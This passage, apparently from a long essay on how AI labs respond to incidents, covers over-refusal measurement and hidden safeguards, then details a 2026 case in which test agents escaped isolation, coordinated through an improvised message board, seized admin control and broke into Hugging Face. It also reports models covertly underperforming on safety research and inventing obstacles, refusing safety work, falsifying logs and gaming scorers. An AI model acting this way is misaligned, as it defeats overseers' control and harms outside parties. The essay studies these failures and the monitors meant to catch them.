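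OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thoughts. Applied to messages, a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier example, catching 95% and wrongly flagging 1%, would be right in about one of every 22 flags. That is far better than one in 1,050, but it would still mean 21 unwanted interventions for each one that might be needed. Because these cases are so rare, OpenAI accepts some false positives, and it compares the task to screening for a rare disease.

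OpenAI's October results showed that ChatGPT now missed fewer people in danger. But OpenAI published no figure for how often ChatGPT treated an ordinary conversation as an emergency, the problem Altman had just admitted, so readers could not tell how the change had affected everyone else.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that users had found the previous model overly cautious or preachy, and that the model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. The new model refused and moralized less. According to the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the overall approach to safety was largely unchanged, so OpenAI seems to have thought that it could remove much of the caution without weakening the underlying protections.

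In May, OpenAI took a more promising approach. A question that is innocent from most people can mean something else from a person who described suicidal thoughts the day before. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry such facts from one conversation to the next in rare, high-risk cases. With these notes, the model can be more careful with a few people without becoming more careful with everyone else, which changing a threshold cannot do.

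On GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of safe responses in difficult tests rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting points, so a rise of 50% could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. This time OpenAI included a check for side effects, which was missing in October, and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes. Preference is a coarse measure, since one unnecessary warning in a thousand chats would hardly change it.

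### Swings from one mistake to the other

Google had the same problem earlier with Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and Google stopped the model from making images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the model to avoid mistakes earlier image generators had made, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog. Google hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Google didn't begin to restore the feature until that August.

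*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) offers a general explanation for such swings. After a serious error, an organization focuses more on safety. As the error recedes into the past, the organization shifts its focus back to other goals and the lesson fades, until another error restarts the cycle. If this is right, an organization that seems to be correcting excessive caution may be starting to forget what it learned.

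ChatGPT's history looks partly like forgetting. OpenAI tightened the rules after a death, announced within about two months that it would relax them, and later cut back refusals again. Commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more enjoyable persisted throughout. But after the relaxation, OpenAI's May update added protection for people at risk, which a company that was only forgetting would have had little reason to build. As refusals fall, results on suicide and self-harm should get worse if OpenAI was forgetting, and improve if it was getting better at distinguishing people at risk from other users. Testing this requires measuring both refusals and those results the same way on every new model, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its old ones.

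### Counting false refusals

Researchers first measured false refusals by writing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* from 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The unsafe prompts are just as important because without them a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

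A hand-written set of 250 prompts is small, and labs can soon train their models to pass it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to generate the 80,000 prompts of *OR-Bench*, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. Among the models they tested, those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. This suggested that labs were making models safer mostly by accepting more false refusals. The link was much weaker in the study of robotic health attendants, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable, although the two studies used very different prompts.

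Current models give far fewer blunt refusals, as HealMed found for medical questions. But a model's refusal rate measures only one layer of the system. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model itself very rarely over-refused on subjects such as user wellbeing, while Fable 5's classifiers were diverting nearly every question about biology. It also reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, a problem Anthropic largely fixed by changing a system prompt. A low refusal rate therefore can't show that a product answers ordinary users' questions or is safe for vulnerable users.

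Capability tests can measure part of the performance lost to the other layers. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that accepted fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The gap between them is roughly how much the fallback added to the score. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 got no credit for any task that triggered its safeguards. It scored 17.1%, while Opus 5, which Anthropic sells as a less capable model, scored 26.9%. Opus 5 is also newer, so the safeguards may explain only some of that difference.

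None of these tests measures how often real users meet a false refusal. To find out, a lab has to have people judge a random sample of blocked requests from ordinary use. If reviewers find that 940 of 1,000 blocked requests were harmless, the lab knows that about 94% of its blocks are mistakes and can weigh those mistakes against the harm the other 6% might have done.

### Answering the safe part

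A filter or a refusal offers only two outcomes, which makes the threshold harder to choose than it needs to be. OpenAI previously trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. In August 2025, it introduced another approach with GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. This approach applies the safety standard to the model's answer instead of the user's request, and trains the model to be as helpful as it can without including anything dangerous.

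The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A question about the electrical current needed to set off fireworks could come from a display technician or someone building a bomb. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions with exact figures | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
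| General principles, safety rules and where to find the manufacturer's limits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores multiply, an answer has to do reasonably well on both. The model usually can't tell who is asking, and it no longer needs to guess. OpenAI reported that safe completions made models safer on dual-use questions and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Under the threshold rule, a partial answer reduces the harm of wrongly suspecting someone, as Fable 5's fallback does.

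The approach works less well when the question asks for the dangerous detail itself. A technician who needs the exact current gets little from general principles. An attacker may be able to assemble a dangerous answer from several safe ones, which is one reason to give a model context from earlier conversations. A partial answer can also mislead a user who doesn't realize it is incomplete.

### Caution that users can't see

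When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately had the model give weakened answers to requests for help developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. This safeguard was in addition to the open fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman reports that the critics included safety specialists who usually side with the company, and that one policy expert called the safeguard "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized the next day and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for gaps, which means it takes longer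 to make robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives.

The trade-off is real, but Anthropic had left out how much more harm a false positive does when nobody knows about it. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, while someone who gets a subtly worse answer may spend a week on a bad design and blame their own idea. They also can't report the mistake, so the lab never learns that the filter was wrong. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

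Models can become overcautious about AI research without anyone intending it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in a simulated lab as coding assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part, citing concerns about the direction of the research, its scope, or their own involvement in training AI. Safety research often involves building deceptive models or writing harmful prompts, so it resembles the misconduct that labs train models to avoid. The refusals slowed useful work, but the researchers could see and count them.

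OpenAI found a less visible form in its GPT-6 Astra model. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which the company published in November 2026, describes the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research to make models more capable and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. The safety framing alone reduced the completed work by more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

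The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so it can't say whether training made the model too cautious or whether something else produced behavior that looks like caution.

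OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and ordinary use would have been a poor way to find it. A lab needs about 490 independent graded items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. A researcher who gave the model a few dozen tasks would see most of them fail, as they would have anyway, and would probably conclude that the tasks were hard.

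## Early warnings that taught too little

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Agents had already got around both limits in May, and staff had noticed. In this unusually well-documented case of underlearning, OpenAI then missed two more chances to see how serious the problem was.

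### What each team knew

The trouble began on May 8, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. By May 26, agents were also using it to reach the internet. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access around then, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

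On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. On-call staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders found an unauthorized administrator account and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator control and switched to a rebuilt copy. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

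Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Other activity set off OpenAI's alarm on July 19, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

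| When | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet | No wider response |
| June 27 | On-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems | The run continued |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |

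The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although two groups of colleagues had already seen the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, mentions the team in May but not the alert in June.

### Why the repair looked sufficient

The July repair was a sensible fix for the problem responders thought they had. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed, which would have reassured anyone who was checking.

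But the repair was a brittle patch that closed one route and left the agents just as inclined to look for others. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, a research model it never meant to release, during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and reach the internet. After the rebuild, its agents still had access to a shared service, and many still had tasks they couldn't solve. They soon found a different way to leave messages.

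If the responders had known about the messages, they would have had reason to expect more flaws to turn up. Closing a flaw may well end the problem when a single agent found it, but when many agents share what they find, another flaw will probably turn up soon. Agents could even learn from ones that had stopped running. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

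### Unsolved tasks and missing monitors

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The tasks that led to the first message board in May had the same problem, since the agents couldn't get the files they needed. A team that compared the two cases might have spotted the common cause before July, just as the airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's study found that hurry was behind two very different accidents. The team could also have counted the unsolved tasks without waiting for an intrusion. A hard test should contain some tasks that no model has solved, but a lab can check whether those tasks are solvable.

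OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used them on many training runs and on most internal work by coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That test favors the monitors, because staff had since used lessons from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behavior. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the run continued after the June alert, which came two weeks before the breach.

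When staff reviewed the training records, they found another warning that they would have missed by only counting cases. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

### The outside investigation

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board by July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

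Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive for breaking in. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had done it to get the test's solutions. The statement also described the test environment as "highly isolated" and didn't mention the earlier warnings. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. They could have submitted the answers and passed. OpenAI's August summary describes the same mistaken belief, but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver.

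The agents' goal affects which fix makes sense. If they were looking for solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to fool a scorer, they would have had a reason to attack any system that appeared to hold information about the scorer.

The two accounts also give different figures for impossible tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, well above the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved. Both figures could be right if models had solved some of the impossible tasks by cheating. In that case, OpenAI's count of 198 would leave out some of the tasks that lead agents to cheat.

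The two accounts also differ on agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of their transcripts, all small and obvious experiments. The statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log afterwards, since the outside team found no case of that either. Even so, agents that get better at falsifying records could mislead a monitor that relies on them.

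The investigation can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI limited its scope to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the events in May and the company's response, so most of what is public about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say the text notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

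METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents invented results, escaped from a test or acted against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model in this case because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

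### Why a narrow escape can reassure people

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck made the difference. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and clearly above the one who failed.

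In a later experiment, students ran a simulated vehicle day by day, with payoffs for their results. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt less at risk and made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the calculated probability of failure, which people may not revise even as they start to feel safer.

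An escape that does no harm can be some evidence of safety and still raise a lab's estimate of the overall risk. Suppose a lab thinks that agents will get out of their test environment in 1% of runs and that half of those escapes will do harm, which makes the overall risk 0.5%. In the next 100 runs, agents get out ten times and harm nobody. The lab can reasonably think that escapes are less likely to do harm than it thought. But if agents get out in 10% of runs and even a tenth of those escapes would do harm, the overall risk is 1%, twice the original estimate.

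People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. Visible damage also matters. In a hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of no near miss. Those who learned of a near miss with obvious damage did not become less careful. The near miss without damage made people more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

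OpenAI's responses fit this pattern. The events of May and June caused no obvious damage and got little response. The outage did, and OpenAI responded the next day, though mainly to the part that had visibly broken. But there is no public evidence of how safe the staff felt, and a simpler explanation for July is that the responders lacked facts their colleagues had.

### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

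Most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, according to AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake with training environments. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments and a person had to judge each flag, but reviewers dismissed some correct ones, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. By the spring of 2026, it was building environments faster than it could check them.

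Even careful reviewers could get into the habit of dismissing warnings. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags on training environments are false. A reviewer who dismisses every flag unread will be right 90% of the time, and the mistakes will cause no immediate trouble. A model may learn to cheat in one of the faulty environments, but staff may not notice for months, and they are unlikely to trace the cheating back to the flag. But if the reviewer removes a good environment, the colleague who built it may complain the same day.

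A lab can counter this by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the original decision. If six of 100 sampled flags turn out to be correct and reviewers have dismissed 5,000 in total, they have probably let through about 300 faulty environments, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 630. Anthropic says it is making flags harder to dismiss and working to improve the monitors' precision. Unless the monitors improve, making flags harder to dismiss would also keep more sound environments out of use.

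Anthropic had a gap like OpenAI's. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar incidents and found break-ins by its own models, including the one from January. It later simulated the Hugging Face attack to test its models. Acting on another company's incident is an easy way to learn, but by the time of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's own records had contained a warning for six months.

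### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. It plans to specify which behaviors count as severe, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

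In June, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Similarly, the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Columbia* had to prove the danger before anyone would investigate it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the June alert was false, which they couldn't have done because they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe, and network scanning during a hacking test might not have. OpenAI's planned list of triggers also includes unauthorized coordination between agents, a trigger that could have caught the problem as early as May.

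Such a rule will also cause needless pauses. Suppose a monitor reads 50,000 runs a month, five of which contain a serious breach. If it catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other runs, it will send about 50 false alerts and four or five real ones. Staff will needlessly pause about ten runs a month if they can clear 80% of the false alerts in half an hour, and about 40 if they can clear only 20%. Giving staff better tools for checking alerts could save as much work as improving the monitor.

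Ten needless pauses a month do little harm if each wastes a few hours of computing, but they do more if each ruins a test that has been running for days. A lab therefore has good reason to build tests that it can suspend and resume.

Frequent false alarms might also teach staff to ignore real ones. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study that looked for this "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran later threatened it. The researchers didn't find the effect, but how residents respond to two warnings in one season is weak evidence of how engineers will respond to 50 alerts a month.

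The deadline also gives staff an incentive to declare an alert false, since doing so avoids a pause. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. about a colleague's week-long test may do this too readily. Randomly rechecking dismissed alerts would help here too.

The 30-minute rule wouldn't have covered the most important decision in July, which was to restart testing after the crash. OpenAI's plan to specify who can approve a restart is more relevant, but that person also needs to know what to ask for, such as a short trial with a few closely watched agents. Since agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart, such a trial might well have exposed the problem.

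### When fear of overreacting becomes an excuse

Each of OpenAI's decisions has a reasonable defense. One odd event is weak evidence, scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, and a lab that stops work whenever something unfamiliar happens will get little done. These are good reasons not to overlearn, but people can also use them to justify doing nothing.

The advice applies mainly to firm conclusions and lasting changes. One sighting of agents exchanging messages was enough reason to search the logs for more messages and tell the security team, but not to retrain a model, because it couldn't show how often the agents did this or why. Suppose following up an odd sighting costs $4,000 of staff time, and one follow-up in 500 prevents an incident that would cost $10 million. Each follow-up then saves $20,000 on average, so the lab should do it even though 499 in 500 will find nothing important.

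However, hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know that it happened, can make us unfair to the people involved. The sighting in May stands out now because an intrusion followed it. OpenAI doesn't say how many other strange reports its staff received that spring, and if there were hundreds, this one would have been much harder to pick out. Similarly, the pause in training after the incident surely disrupted more work than stopping one test in June would have, but in June the incident was only a possibility. OpenAI's own accounts differ in how critical they are. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

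It is fairer to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it, as if no intrusion had followed. The May sighting still deserved a wider response, because agents were on the internet when OpenAI had forbidden it, and people could see that a control had failed without predicting an attack. The June decision is the easiest to defend, because the staff were looking at a hacking test where some scanning was normal, although they also knew about the message board.

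The July restart is the hardest to defend. OpenAI resumed the same kind of test two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, without having worked out how the agents were cooperating. Restarting would have been a mistake even if the agents had then behaved perfectly, just as the decisions of Dillon and Tinsley's lucky manager were no better than the identical decisions of the one who failed.

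## Telling a proportionate fix from an overcorrection

A lab can judge its response to an incident more fairly if staff decide beforehand what evidence would count for or against the fix. No lab or researcher seems to have published a full procedure for this. The six steps below combine existing methods, each used or recommended for part of the problem.

1. Contain the failure with something easy to undo. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly.
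2. Write down rival explanations and what each one predicts. March and colleagues count a lesson as valid only if it helps people predict what happens, and Anthropic used reruns of transcripts to tell explanations apart.
3. Test the fix on held-out variants of the failure and on harmless requests that closely resemble it. Anthropic's separation of training data from tests is the source for the variants. The harmless requests come from XSTest and from Xue and colleagues.
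4. Compare models trained with the fix to models trained without it, over several training runs. Anthropic's forked training of Mythos 5 is the nearest example, though it had only one run on each side.
5. Set a date or condition for removing the fix. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave each team criteria to meet before it could return to its old job. A lab can set similar criteria for a filter.
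6. Keep checking a random sample of what the fix blocks. Denrell and March's hot stove effect is the reason, since a lab that stops looking can't find out that its fear was mistaken.

### Predictions and harmless comparisons

Newer Claude models did much less harm than Mythos 5 in simulations of the July 2026 incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

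| What staff could try | If training improved the models | If newer models recognize tests |
|---|---|---|
| Make the scenario more convincing | The newer models still rarely attack | They attack more often |
| Compare runs that mention a test of conduct with runs that don't | Little difference | Fewer attacks in runs that mention one |
| Tell Mythos 5 that it is in a test of its conduct | It still attacks often | It attacks about as rarely as newer models |

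If both explanations are partly right, the results will fall in between. But writing the predictions down first makes it harder for staff to read every result as support for the explanation they already preferred.

Anthropic's tests of its existing safeguards show why a fix should also be tested on harmless behavior. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the break-ins it studied closely. But they triggered near the start, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would presumably have stopped a well-behaved model too. Even when staff scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they flag so much.

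A more selective safeguard had mixed results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier can deny individual actions that look dangerous. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked unusually like a normal exercise. A lab that tested the classifier only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have judged it much more effective. Anthropic has since built monitors to block escapes from test environments. It says they catch these incidents reliably, but has not published their false alarm rate.

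If the fix involves training and the lab makes only one run with it and one without, a useless fix has an even chance of looking better than no fix. With three runs of each, the chance that all three models trained with a useless fix score better than all three trained without it falls to one in 20, and with four of each to one in 70. A line in the system prompt is much easier to test, because staff can compare the same model with and without it.

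### A worked example

The chatbot that gave a painkiller's maximum daily dose as a single dose can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Staff write 200 held-out variants of the dangerous question and 2,000 harmless medicine questions that resemble it. Without the fix, the chatbot answers 60 of the variants dangerously and refuses 20 of the harmless questions. With the fix, it answers 12 variants dangerously and refuses 110 harmless questions.

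Failures have fallen from 30% to 6%, and false refusals have risen from 1% to 5.5%. The net effect depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose a million ordinary conversations contain one dangerous question and 2,000 harmless look-alikes. The fix then prevents 1 × 0.24 = 0.24 failures per million conversations and causes 2,000 × 0.045 = 90 false refusals. It is worthwhile only if one failure is at least 90/0.24 = 375 times as bad as one false refusal.

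On the test sheet, the fix prevented 48 failures and added 90 refusals, or about two refusals for each failure prevented. In use, it adds 375 refusals for each failure prevented, because harmless questions are much more common outside the test.

| Cost of one failure, in false refusals | Harm prevented per million conversations | Harm added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 90 | Drop the fix |
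| 100 | 24 | 90 | Drop the fix |
| 375 | 90 | 90 | No difference |
| 1,000 | 240 | 90 | Keep it |
| 20,000 | 4,800 | 90 | Keep it |

The first row would suit a harmless verbal tic such as the goblins, and the last could suit the painkiller case. A failure in that case is a dangerous answer, and most parents may check the packet, as the first one did. But if one dangerous answer in 50 leads to a poisoned child, and the lab considers a poisoning a million times as bad as a false refusal, each failure counts as much as 20,000 false refusals.

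The lab also has to allow for errors in the rates.

| What the lab is unsure about | Range | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The two test results | 95% interval, if the questions are independent | About 255 to 550 |
| Dangerous questions per million conversations | 0.025 to 5.6, after finding one in a million | 67 to 15,000 |
| Refusals of all other requests | No increase, or one more per 10,000 | 375 to 790 |

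The break-even cost depends far more on how common dangerous questions are than on anything in the tests. The range in the second row is the earlier interval for a single event in a million conversations, and writing more variants wouldn't narrow it. If staff searched ten million conversations and found ten dangerous questions, the break-even cost would lie between about 200 and 780.

The last row covers requests that look nothing like the incident. A fix that refuses one more of every 10,000 such requests adds about 100 false refusals per million conversations, more than it adds among the look-alikes. A test on 2,000 ordinary requests would miss the increase about 82% of the time, so the lab has to watch for it in real use.

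In the painkiller case, none of these uncertainties alone changes the conclusion, because 20,000 is above the top of every range. If a failure were only 50 times as bad as a refusal, the lab should drop the fix whichever figure in the table was right. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the decision would depend on how common dangerous questions are, and staff would do better to find that out than to argue about the fix.

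A fix that beats doing nothing can still be the wrong choice. Suppose a narrower version leaves 20 failures on the variants instead of 12, but refuses only 30 of the harmless questions. Per million conversations, it prevents 0.20 failures and causes 10 false refusals. The broader version prevents another 0.04 failures and adds 80 refusals, so it is better only if a failure is more than 2,000 times as bad as a refusal.

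Users' questions and the model itself will change, so this verdict shouldn't be permanent. Staff could agree to remove the fix once a new model, tested without it, gives dangerous answers to fewer than 6% of fresh variants. Until then, they could read 200 of the blocked questions each month, and they should also confirm that the fix is still running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons.

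### Freezes, pauses and the conditions for ending them

A lab can't easily run the same comparison on a company-wide response, but it can still ask whether the response can be reversed, what its downsides are and under what conditions it would end.

Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month in April 2026, partly because of the backlog of unchecked environments and partly because staff had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. They traced this to several faults in the software. Anthropic rebuilt that software, wrote a specification for environments and rewards, and asked the environments' builders to test and repair them during the freeze. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

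This looks like a proportionate response. Anthropic was reacting to several related faults rather than one alarming event, and it could lift a freeze on changes at any time. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments, which is a high rate for something that shapes every model trained on it. They didn't know that figure when they began, but a lab in the same position could estimate it with little effort before deciding whether to stop everything. If staff checked 200 environments at random and found 20 faulty, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 15%.

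It is less clear how much the freeze helped. Anthropic suspects that its heavy investment in checking environments prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with 80 faulty environments makes this plausible, but because those incidents didn't happen, Anthropic could easily believe this even if it were false. The company could partly test this by publishing the share of faulty environments in a random sample taken since the freeze.

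Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work after July 2026. The table shows where each pause stood in late August.

| What stopped | Condition for resuming | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacking tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Testers commit to isolation, clear limits and live monitoring | Resumed |
| Anthropic's own hacking tests | A classifier that blocks escapes, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed after a brief pause |
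| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | A similar classifier, plus manual review or a newer version for some | Some still paused |
| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Each kind of work meets new security requirements | Some resumed, others awaiting upgrades |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Paused for two weeks |
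| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | On hold |

OpenAI resumed its research one type of work at a time and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This is more proportionate than restarting everything on a single date, because low-risk work can restart early.

Some of the conditions are easier to verify than others. Staff can check whether a classifier is running, but "more evidence of alignment" could mean many things, and OpenAI hasn't published a threshold. With a condition that vague, a lab may restart when commercial pressure is greatest or stay cautious long after it has reason to. OpenAI could state in advance which results from the smaller runs would let the large one start and which would keep it on hold.

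Smaller runs may also fail to show what a larger one will do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's condition is still sensible because a problem in the small runs would be a good reason to wait, though a clean result would be much weaker evidence that the large run is safe.

OpenAI had more than one reason to pause. On August 7 it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Committing to a response before an incident helps a company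 avoid overreacting, because it isn't deciding in a panic. If OpenAI would have had to pause for Astra anyway, the pause can't be an overcorrection to the Hugging Face incident, even if that incident revealed less than people thought.

The monitoring that OpenAI added is permanent and more expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Detectors that need little computing power check every step of a model's output and pass only what looks suspicious to investigators that need more. A lab that spends $10 million a month on monitored computing would spend another $2 million on monitoring, which would pay for itself by preventing one $100 million incident every 50 months. The lab could compare that rate with how often its monitors stop serious incidents that no other safeguard would have caught.

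### Fixing the event or fixing the class

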